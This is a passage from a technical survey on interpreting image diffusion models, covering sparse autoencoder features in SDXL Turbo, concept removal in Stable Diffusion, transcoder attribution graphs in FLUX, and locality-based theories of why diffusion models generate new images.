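Some of the early and late failures may also come from bad matches between the separate dictionaries. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style entries from the middle step's dictionary, then looked in the other two for the entries with the most similar words, but those words are names of objects, which describe a style poorly. For passes with the prompt, the dictionaries explained between 37% and 65% of the variance in the activations, compared with over 88% for the DINOv2 dictionary, so they could have missed a useful style direction.

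### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo do

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) begins with SDXL Turbo, a version of the later Stable Diffusion model SDXL that its developers retrained to make a picture in only one to four steps. Surkov and colleagues switched off the 11 cross-attention blocks in its U-Net one at a time and chose the four that affected the pictures most. They trained autoencoders on the updates from these blocks, using 1.5 million prompts and 384 million vectors per block.

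They examined the most active entries for a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. The table gives examples and shows how consistent the entries in each block are. They measured consistency by averaging the CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same entry, and did the same for single neurons.

| Block | Apparent role | Entries active for the sloth | Similarity, entries | Similarity, neurons |
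|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Tuxedo, strings of lights, people in the background | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | Lower right of faces, necks, the picture's border | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and light | Shadows, animal hair, glowing lights | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Similarity was 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt. The entries were more consistent than neurons in every block, but only slightly in the bottleneck, mid.0, whose role the researchers could not determine.

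Interventions mostly supported these roles. Switching off an entry for strings of lights in the composition block removed the lights. In the style block, strengthening and weakening an entry often had opposite effects, such as more shadow and more light. GPT-4o captioned the composition block's entries from the pictures that activated them, and Surkov and colleagues then turned on each entry with an empty prompt. The resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the captions, close to the 0.21 for pictures that naturally activate the entries and above the 0.12 for random ones. So the captions also predicted what the entries would do, at least in that block. GPT-4o's captions for the other blocks were not good enough to use.

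They also measured how far an edit's effect spreads. According to the paper's text, when they strongly weakened an entry, pixels where the entry was active changed 4.7 times as much as pixels elsewhere for the style block, 2.7 times for the detail block and 1.3 times for the composition block. The example pictures fit this, but the table's caption reverses the two areas.

### Transferring features between pictures

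In their main test, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise and from prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny", and software outlined the animals. The researchers then generated the bunny again while subtracting some of the entries active in the bunny and adding some of those active in the pig. A good method should make the picture match the pig prompt more closely while changing little else. The test covered 296 pairs in nine categories of edit.

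Dictionary entries did better than neurons in every category except deleting an object. They also did better than simple steering, which was still very effective. Simple steering moves the block's whole update from one picture to the other, while the dictionary has the advantage of letting researchers move only part of it. When the researchers transferred more entries at normal strength, the result approached that of simple steering, as expected, since all the entries together add up to nearly the whole update.

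The style block supplied the most entries for changes of colour, material, background and style, and the detail block supplied the most for the other changes. The composition block supplied few, although its entries had large effects when the researchers used them by hand. Pictures that share their noise and most of their prompt probably have similar compositions already, so there is little to transfer.

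When researchers tried to delete an object, it often moved instead. In an image generated from a prompt for a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, the laptop they removed reappeared elsewhere. The word "laptop" was still in the prompt, so the network could still draw one where they had not intervened.

### From one step to many

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step runs, but they still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo took four steps and when the original SDXL took 20. Entries also had recognisable effects in SDXL. An entry for tiger texture, for example, put stripes on a cat and on a pirate's face. Starting the edit later in the run preserved more of the original picture, and entries from the style block took effect later than those from the composition block.

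This is good evidence that the dictionary describes more than a quirk of one-step generation. But SDXL Turbo is a retrained copy of SDXL, so the result provides little evidence about unrelated models. Flux, which uses a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, needed its own autoencoder. That autoencoder's dictionary entries, again learned from one step, also worked over 4 and 25 steps.

In SDXL, the researchers had to account for classifier-free guidance, which combines predictions made with and without the prompt. Shifting both predictions by $\delta$ leaves their difference unchanged, so the result moves by only $\delta$. Shifting only the prediction with the prompt moves the result by $(1+\omega)\delta$, where $\omega$ is the guidance strength. Adding the tiger texture to both passes had no visible effect, even at twice the strength. Adding it to the pass with the prompt and subtracting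 it from the pass without the prompt worked best.

Surkov and colleagues found that the set of active entries soon came to change little from one step to the next. Small changes can add up, though, so the first and last steps may still use different entries. If each step's list of strengths had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the one before, lists five steps apart could in principle have a similarity of zero. The result is therefore compatible with the changes Tinaz and colleagues found between early and late steps. Surkov and colleagues also point out that composition comes before material and style both across the steps of an ordinary diffusion model and across the blocks of SDXL Turbo within a single step.

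### Making a picture that activates a feature

Another way to interpret a feature is to create an input that activates it as strongly as possible. Researchers have long done this for image classifiers by starting with noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. In a diffusion model, the right input also depends on the step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted the method to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on pictures in 50 artistic styles:

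1. Find up to three noise levels, out of 1,000, at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active.
2. Generate a starting picture while steering the feature, and compress it into a latent.
3. Adjust the latent 100 times to increase the feature's activation at the chosen noise level. Before each pass, the program can add the amount of noise that the network expects there.
4. Penalise values outside the decoder's usual range, smooth out fine-grained noise, and decode the result.

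Working on the latent avoids running the adjustments back through the decoder, which would take about ten times as long. The steered starting picture was essential because every attempt starting from random noise ended in noise.

The best example is a feature whose optimised pictures show strokes running from the upper left to the lower right. The natural pictures that activate it share a diagonal composition that is easy to miss, but no object or texture. Optimising for another feature produced human figures at two of its three noise levels and nearly blank pictures at the third. Pictures for single channels of the same layer were less clear, and one channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur.

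Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged these results by eye, without a numerical score or a study of other viewers. They tuned the settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 dictionary features, choosing those that gave the best-looking pictures. They also made each picture with and without the added noise and reported the better one. The diagonal and human features are numbers 9984 and 10331, outside those 30, so we can't tell how many features they looked at to find these clear examples.

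The optimised pictures also activated the diagonal feature at 7 to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use, so they may exaggerate what it responds to. A two-choice test with the optimised picture as the only example would help check this.

### Removing an object from the model's output

If a feature stands for horses, suppressing it should remove horses and leave everything else alone. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one autoencoder on activations from all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored entry $i$ for a concept by comparing its average activation $\mu_i$ on pictures with the concept and pictures without it, separately at each step:

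$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{with}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{without}}}.$$

An entry that supplies 6% of the total activation for horses and 1% for other pictures scores 0.05. When a high-scoring entry is more active than usual, the method multiplies its strength by $\gamma\,\mu_i^{\text{with}}$, where $\gamma$ is negative. With $\gamma = -2$ and $\mu_i^{\text{with}} = 1.5$, a strength of 3 becomes −9. Setting the strength to 0 would be enough to remove the entry's contribution. The autoencoder never produces negative strengths, so the edited vector may be unlike anything the U-Net normally receives.

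Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that it often was. With a typical value of $\gamma$, about half the edited vectors had lengths outside the usual range. The researchers also tried a gentler method. It uses the same dictionary entries only to find the patches that contain the object, then replaces those patches' vectors with vectors from elsewhere in the same picture. The table compares the two methods on 20 kinds of object, in percent:

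| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing entries | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| Replacing patches | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |

Without any removal, 2% of pictures had artefacts, such as grey blobs. Replacing patches reduced the artefacts from 98% to 4% when removing birds, but only from 57% to 53% when removing dogs. The removal score is misleading on its own, because it counts a horse as removed if the classifier fails to recognise it in a ruined picture. Cassano and colleagues developed patch replacement themselves and used a vision-language model to detect the artefacts, but people confirmed the general pattern. In a sample of pictures from SAEmnesia, a related method that also suppresses entries, 18 annotators found artefacts in 90.7%, while the vision-language model found them in 39.5%.

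The entries were better at locating objects than at removing them, but they didn't mark every relevant patch. Replacing only the marked patches gave a removal score of 49%. Replacing the neighbouring patches as well raised it to 85%, apparently because they also carried information about the object. Similarly, DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries are active on the grass around a rabbit.

Neither method removes the model's ability to draw the object, since the weights stay the same. Short prompt prefixes optimised to bring the object back lowered the removal score from 84% to 34% for suppressed entries and from 85% to 28% for patch replacement. Anyone with a copy of the model can also run it without the autoencoder.

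Removing one object can also degrade images of similar objects. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) explains that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations with few dictionary entries, which encourages related concepts to share them. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) finds that removing "horse" by other means can also spoil pictures of donkeys and zebras, so the dictionary isn't the only cause.

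### Steering as evidence

A successful edit is stronger evidence if a random direction of the same size doesn't have the same effect. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) includes this control in a test that steered a model towards "cat" on 40 prompts for trucks and 40 for dogs. On the truck prompts, the cat direction and a random direction damaged the trucks equally, but only the cat direction added cats, in five pictures. On the dog prompts, the cat direction removed dogs and added cats, while the random direction did neither. The researchers chose the cat direction by contrasting cats with dogs, so steering towards cats also meant steering away from dogs. Without the random direction, someone might have taken the damage to the trucks as evidence that the model links trucks and cats internally.

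A successful edit doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction in normal use, because the edit may be strong enough to override other routes that information takes through the model. Tinaz and colleagues needed very strong edits to move objects, and they suspect this is because information bypasses the bottleneck through the skip connections and the pass without a prompt.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski steered the feature for diagonal compositions, it produced no consistent diagonals, even though both the images optimised to activate it and its natural examples had them. The feature might detect diagonals without helping to draw them, or they may have steered it at the wrong strength or denoising steps.

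Steering a "palm tree" entry also doesn't explain how the network gets from the prompt and the noise to that entry at a particular position. Nor does it show whether the tree comes from general knowledge or a memorised training image. To explain the computation, researchers have to connect entries across blocks and steps into circuits, as some have begun to do in diffusion transformers.

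## Tracing circuits in diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, replace the U-Net with a transformer. The noisy latent becomes a list of image tokens, one for each small patch. Every block keeps the same number of tokens, so there is no bottleneck. In this design, called a multimodal diffusion transformer, the prompt's tokens change from block to block along with the image tokens and can take in information from them. In a Stable Diffusion U-Net, image positions read from prompt vectors that stay the same throughout the network.

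### Two streams of tokens

The text tokens and the image tokens form two streams. A two-stream block works as follows:

1. Each stream uses its own weights to compute the vectors that attention needs.
2. A single attention step covers all the tokens of both streams, so a patch can read from a word and a word can read from a patch.
3. The block splits the result into two parts and adds each part to its own stream.
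4. Each stream passes its tokens one by one through its own MLP, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, and adds the output.

The streams exchange information only in step 2.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1 schnell, a version of Flux that makes a picture in four denoising steps. It has 19 two-stream blocks, followed by 38 blocks that process text and image tokens together with shared weights. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it uses 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens. Counting one vector per token after each block, a single picture involves

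$$(1{,}024 + 512) \times (19 + 38) \times 4 = 350{,}208$$

vectors. Each has 3,072 entries, for a total of about 1.08 billion numbers. Many of the text vectors belong to padding, because the program fills every prompt up to 512 tokens.

### How architecture, layer and noise level affect features

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram compared U-Nets with transformers in *Revelio*, a 2025 conference paper. They ran labelled photographs through several diffusion models at different noise levels, with an empty prompt, and trained a small classifier on each layer's frozen activations. The table shows how accurately the classifiers named cat and dog breeds. Noise levels are out of 1,000, and DiT is an early diffusion transformer.

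| Model | Layer | Accuracy at level 25 (%) | Accuracy at level 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Bottleneck | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Second upsampling block | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| DeepFloyd IF (U-Net) | Second upsampling block | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| DiT | Block 10 | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6 | 83.0 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepFloyd IF's features are more sensitive to the noise level because it removes noise from pixels instead of latents. That can't be the whole explanation, because DiT works on latents and its accuracy also fell by 5.6 to 6.6 points, compared with less than 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

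They also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and measured how consistently the photographs that most activate an entry belong to one category. The second upsampling block had the purest entries for breeds, while the bottleneck had the purest for broader categories, such as elephants and sailing ships. This measure is rough because it is the standard deviation of the category numbers, so an entry that mixes categories 1 and 2 counts as purer than one that mixes 1 and 30, even if the numbering is arbitrary.

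In Stable Diffusion 1.5, some dictionary entries grouped photographs by pose or layout, such as dogs seen from the side. Kim and colleagues found no such entries in DiT. They also mapped the three main directions in which activations vary across a picture. The maps followed objects in Stable Diffusion's U-Net but not in DiT, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer holds less spatially organised information. But the models had different training data, and three directions can miss a lot of the variation. Dictionaries from other diffusion transformers do contain local features.

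One such dictionary comes from Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*. They trained autoencoders on all 28 blocks of PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer. Because activations have different ranges at high and low noise, their autoencoder first adjusts each activation vector $x$ to the noise level $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and a small network learns the two functions of $t$. On new pictures, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962, even without the adjustment.

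Huang and colleagues found entries for near and far regions, shadows, objects such as birds, and parts such as an eagle's beak. They conclude that the model organises concepts in a hierarchy. However, they searched for entries using sets of pictures that contained a chosen element. This method can show that PixArt-α represents beaks, but the researchers grouped the concepts into levels themselves.

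Huang and colleagues also report that analyzing steps separately confirms that diffusion transformers generate pictures from coarse to fine. The better reconstruction shows only that activations change with the noise level, which would also happen if texture came before layout, so it isn't evidence for this order.

### From a list of features to a computation

Suppose an autoencoder finds a "stop sign" feature in one block and a "red" feature in a later one, both active for the same picture. The first may cause the second, or something else in the prompt may cause both. To find out, a researcher has to trace the signal through the MLPs between them. This is hard with an ordinary autoencoder because each feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the strength of the link has to be estimated again for every input.

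A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each feature reads one direction from the MLP's input and writes another to its output. The nonlinearity now applies to each feature separately, so the link between two features depends on how well the first one's write direction matches the second one's read direction.

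Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, serves all four denoising steps, and adjusts its input to the noise level, as in *TIDE*. For two blocks, they also trained versions without the adjustment. Leaving it out made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, it roughly doubled the error in block 6, and in block 12 the transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

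To trace one feature for one prompt at one step, they run the model once and then hold several things fixed:

- **Attention weights.** Each token keeps reading from the same tokens in the same proportions.
- **Normalisation.** The factors that rescale each token's vector keep their values from that run.
- **Transcoder errors.** The difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction enters as a constant.

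Everything between two features is now linear. The target feature's total input before ReLU, $h^*$, is therefore exactly a constant $b$ plus a sum of contributions:

$$h^* - b = \sum_i A_i.$$

A source feature with strength $z_i$ and writing direction $d_i$ contributes $A_i = z_i\,(g_i \cdot d_i)$ to the target, where $g_i$ is the target's reading direction, carried back through the fixed steps to the place where the source writes. The sum of contributions to the target also includes terms from the prompt's embeddings, the noisy latent and the transcoder errors.

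Suppose "red" reads along $(1, 0.5)$. A "stop sign" feature with strength 2 writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a "white" feature with strength 1.5 writes along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their contributions to "red" are $2 \times 1.0 = 2$ and $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$. With no constant term, the total is 1.25, so "red" is active although the prompt specified white.

Repeating the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, gives an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from another. Because attention covers both streams, arrows can run from text to image and from image to text. Computing a graph took about 40 minutes on one high-end processor, and the graph for a typical image feature began with about 10,000 points. The researchers added up each feature's contributions across positions and removed weak ones, which left a median of 310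 points and about 16,000 arrows. That was still too much for a person to take in at once, so the researchers inspected 50 to 100 points in each graph and grouped similar features by hand.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

When prompted with "a white stop sign", FLUX.1 schnell usually draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature in block 10 that is active on red regions of any object. Text features on the words "stop sign" that are associated with red things contributed positively to it, and outweighed the negative contributions from features for "white". On this account, the words activate a learned association in the early text blocks, attention carries it to the image patches, and the association outweighs the colour in the prompt.

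To test this, the researchers suppressed the red feature, either alone or together with three text features from the graph. They used prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 random starts each. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of pictures. Suppressing the text features as well produced it in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

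Changing four features might work better than changing one simply because it changes more. The researchers therefore compared different ways of choosing the three companions, on eight prompts with 30 starts each. An annotator who did not know which method had produced a picture judged the results, in percent:

| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
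|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only, no companions | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's advantage over co-activation, the second-best method, was not statistically significant for colour. The annotator judged that the graph destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points, but a vision-language model that judged the same pictures put the gap at 2.5 points, which was not significant either. Three of the eight prompts were reused from the first test. In FLUX.1 schnell, the graph found a good set of features, but a much simpler method did almost as well.

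The case for the graph is stronger in two other models. In FLUX.1 dev, the graph's features corrected the colour in 81.9% of the pictures where the unmodified model drew the usual one, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects in both models. However, only the vision-language model scored these pictures.

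### From prompt to picture over four steps

Mazur and colleagues also built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. Sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total arrow strength at the first step and 5.4% at the last. FLUX.1 dev showed almost the same change. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream still accounted for about 36% at the end.

Part of this is unsurprising, since the image tokens are almost all noise at the start. An intervention supports the rest. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. This fits the finding that in Stable Diffusion, early edits move objects and late edits change only texture.

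The prompt still affects the last step through the noisy latent, even though the share of text at that step is small. Each graph covers only one step and treats the noisy latent as an input. By the last step, that latent already contains a cat because of the prompt. The cat counts as image information in the graph, which leaves out the earlier steps that connect it to the word.

### Which of these results concern cause

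The classifiers in *Revelio* show that a breed can be decoded from DiT's block 14, but not that DiT uses this information to draw the animal. Huang and colleagues went further by replacing PixArt-α's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's error at predicting noise stayed close to the original, so the dictionary keeps most of the information the later blocks use. Because this tests all the entries together, it doesn't show what any one of them does.

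An attribution graph predicts how single features affect each other, and researchers can test these predictions in the unmodified model, where attention can change. Mazur and colleagues removed one feature at a time at a single position and measured the change in other features. Across 30 graphs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.66 to 0.69, depending on how many sources they had traced. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the stronger links. But the test compared only the sizes of effects, so it can't confirm that a negative arrow, like the one from "white" to "red", lowers its target.

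Evidence for negative arrows has to come from the pictures. One graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to inhibit cat features. Reversing it did not turn any of 36 dogs into cats, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both produced cats in 36% of pictures. The combined test suppressed the dog features less strongly than the separate test did (a factor of −20 instead of −60), so it doesn't fully isolate the text feature's effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

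The tests on red objects multiplied a feature by −80, which reverses it instead of switching it off. SAeUron also reverses features when it removes objects from Stable Diffusion's pictures. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it comes from a run on a different input. Multiplying the feature by zero would test necessity directly, but multiplying it by −80 also pushes the picture away from red, which might remove the colour even if the feature had played only a small part in making the sign red. All the suppressions that annotators judged used negative factors.

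One test included control features. Suppressing a reflection feature in block 11 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of those. The controls, two features with much weaker links in the same graph, changed none of the 85 pictures when multiplied by the same factor. But if the controls were barely active, multiplying them by that factor changed the activations much less, so they would be a weaker control than a random direction of equal size.

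Graphs can also reveal features that a search by activation would miss. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph included features that normally respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". Three annotators judged that suppressing these features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a bat in 87.5% of pictures. The figure from the vision-language model was only 37.5%, because it still labelled many of the plain sticks as bats.

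### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Mazur and colleagues calculated how much of a feature's input, $h^* - b$, each part of the finished graph accounts for. The table gives averages over 51 image features and 35 text features, in percent:

| Source | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Transcoder errors and features left untraced | 30.1 | 3.5 |
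| Prompt embeddings and noisy latent | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Contributions too small to record | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Removed when simplifying the graph | 4.4 | 5.8 |

So for a typical image feature, less than half of the input comes from features that a person could inspect. These percentages describe the input to one feature at one position and step, not the share of a whole picture that the method explains. That share would be much harder to define.

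When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders and left out the error corrections, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their layout and style but differed in textures and small objects. Barez and colleagues report a similar problem in an 18-layer language model, where replacing the MLPs with a related kind of transcoder preserved the model's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

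The transcoders also cover only 16 of the 57 blocks. The path from the red feature in block 10 to the red pixels runs through another 46 blocks, most of which nobody has traced. The researchers can see that suppressing the feature changes the sign's colour, but not how the later blocks produce that change.

The graphs also don't explain why a token reads from one token and not another, because the attention weights are fixed. This matters for prompts such as "a room without a cat", for which FLUX.1 schnell usually draws a cat. The text stream has features for emptiness that respond to "without", but amplifying them removed the cat in only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without any intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it in all 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness forms correctly in the text stream but doesn't reach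 the image stream. If so, the attention weights may well be the reason, since they determine what each patch reads from the prompt.

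## Why small diffusion models produce new images

Attribution graphs can show which features make a stop sign red in FLUX.1 schnell, but they don't explain how a diffusion model can draw a sign that isn't in any of its training images. The training objective doesn't explain this either, because a model that exactly minimised the loss on any finite set of images could only reproduce those images.

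### The exact minimiser

Take one noise level, and write $a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the signal scale and $\sigma^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_t$ for the noise variance. A noisy input $x$ could have come from any of the $N$ training images $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(N)}$. If it came from image $i$, the noise must have been $x - a\,x^{(i)}$. The noise is Gaussian and every image is equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability that image $i$ is the source is

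$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - a\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - a\,x^{(j)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

An estimate $v$ of the clean image has an expected squared error of $\sum_i w_i \lVert x^{(i)} - v\rVert^2$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when $v$ equals the weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat x_0(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,x^{(i)}.$$

Predicting the noise instead of the clean image leads to the same result, since each can be calculated from the other.

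Suppose the training set has two points, −1 and +1, with a signal scale of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.36. The scaled points are −0.8 and 0.8, so a noisy value of 0.2 is 1.0 away from the first and 0.6 from the second. The two exponentials are $e^{-1/0.72} \approx 0.25$ and $e^{-0.36/0.72} \approx 0.61$, so the weights are about 0.29 for −1 and 0.71 for +1. The estimate is $-0.29 + 0.71 \approx 0.42$.

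The sampler continues from 0.42 even though it is not a training point. If it adds no fresh noise and jumps to a signal scale of 0.98, where the noise variance is about 0.04, the value moves to about 0.36. The weight on +1 is now above 0.999999, so the next estimate is almost exactly +1.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe positive feedback in sampling with the exact minimiser of the training loss. The closer a sample gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives, and the more strongly it pulls the sample in. More generally, sampling with the exact minimiser perfectly reverses the noising process, so it has to end where that process began, at the training images.

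Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added a little noise to CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the training set. In a single denoising step, a trained network kept most of each photograph's coarse structure, whereas the exact minimiser of the training loss replaced the photograph with the nearest training image. At high noise, the two gave similar outputs. One likely reason for the difference at low noise is that all the network's training inputs at that noise level lie close to training images, so the loss hardly constrains what it does with a slightly noisy new photograph.

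New images must then come from the ways a network differs from the minimiser. Random differences would produce only noise or blur, so these differences must follow some pattern.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the pattern in convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of input pixels and use the same weights at every position. The limited neighbourhood gives them locality. The shared weights give them translation symmetry, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The researchers solved for the function with the lowest loss among those that obey one or both constraints:

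| Constraint on the network | What the best allowed function can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Translation symmetry | Shifted copies of training images |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

With both constraints the solution is still a weighted average, but every pixel $q$ has its own:

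$$\hat x_0(q) = \sum_p w_p(q)\; p_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_p(q) \propto e^{-\lVert x_{\Omega(q)} - a\,p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x_{\Omega(q)}$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $p$ runs over all training patches of that size, and $p_{\text{centre}}$ is the middle pixel of a patch. Each pixel is still pulled towards training data, but distant pixels can be pulled towards different images. At the end, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

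The simplest case is a training set of one black and one white image, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A picture is then finished if each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, but a black stripe two pixels wide doesn't. In a picture 32 pixels wide, whose edges wrap around, we can divide the columns into 16 pairs and make each pair either black or white. That alone gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible finished pictures from two training images.

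The theory does not predict patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks. They found that the patches shrink as denoising proceeds, and they set the size separately for each noise level. They also adjusted the theory for image borders, which give a network some information about position.

They then started the formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They used small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces, and two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net. The median $r^2$, the share of pixel variation that the formula accounts for, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and the data. The test is demanding because the formula has to predict each picture, not just the average properties of many.

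Like the networks, the formula sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a region can become a leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

Attention removes that restriction by letting distant parts of a picture exchange information. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ fell to about 0.77. The exact minimiser scored about 0.48 on the same pictures, so part of the 0.77 probably reflects broad similarities in colour and brightness that even a poor theory would capture. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, with a clearer outline and a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of attention to future work.

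### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as a property of convolutional networks. Lukoianov and colleagues object that most U-Nets can use the whole image and that transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet both produce new images. They measured how strongly one output pixel depends on each input pixel in a U-Net and in a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The patterns were similar in both models and became more concentrated as the noise fell.

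Their explanation is that nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so a noisy pixel's neighbours carry information about it. This can be seen in the best possible linear denoiser, the Wiener filter. It splits the input along the main directions in which the training images vary. If the images have variance $\lambda_i^2$ along direction $i$, it keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

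of the input along that direction. A direction with variance 4 keeps 80% when the noise variance is 1, and a direction with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

A two-pixel example shows how locality follows. If each pixel has variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates a pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the correlation is only 0.1, as it might be for two distant pixels, the other pixel's weight drops to 0.03. If the correlation is 0.9 but the noise variance is 0.01, the neighbour's weight is 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable. Even without a network, the filter relies on related pixels and gives them less weight as the noise falls.

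The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training picture, in a random colour each time, and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, the central pixel's output now depended on input pixels in the shape of a W. The architecture was unchanged, so the change in the data must have caused the new pattern. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns also differed from one pixel to the next and followed facial structure instead of forming a compact patch.

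They then built their own version of the formula, which takes its neighbourhoods from the training images' correlations instead of measuring them in a trained network. The table shows the average $r^2$ between each method's pictures and those of a trained U-Net without attention:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
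| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Neighbourhoods from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Another U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(A negative value means a worse match than a constant prediction.) Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores far lower here than in their own tests. The 0.30 shows that the fit is sensitive to the set-up, but it doesn't refute the earlier figure of about 0.90, because the two groups used different networks and sampling settings, and one reports means and the other medians.

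The last row matters more for judging the theories. Two networks that differ only in their random start agree closely, so most of the picture is in principle predictable from the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Both formulas leave much of it unexplained, especially for digits. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs uses only correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes the neighbourhoods are the same for every input.

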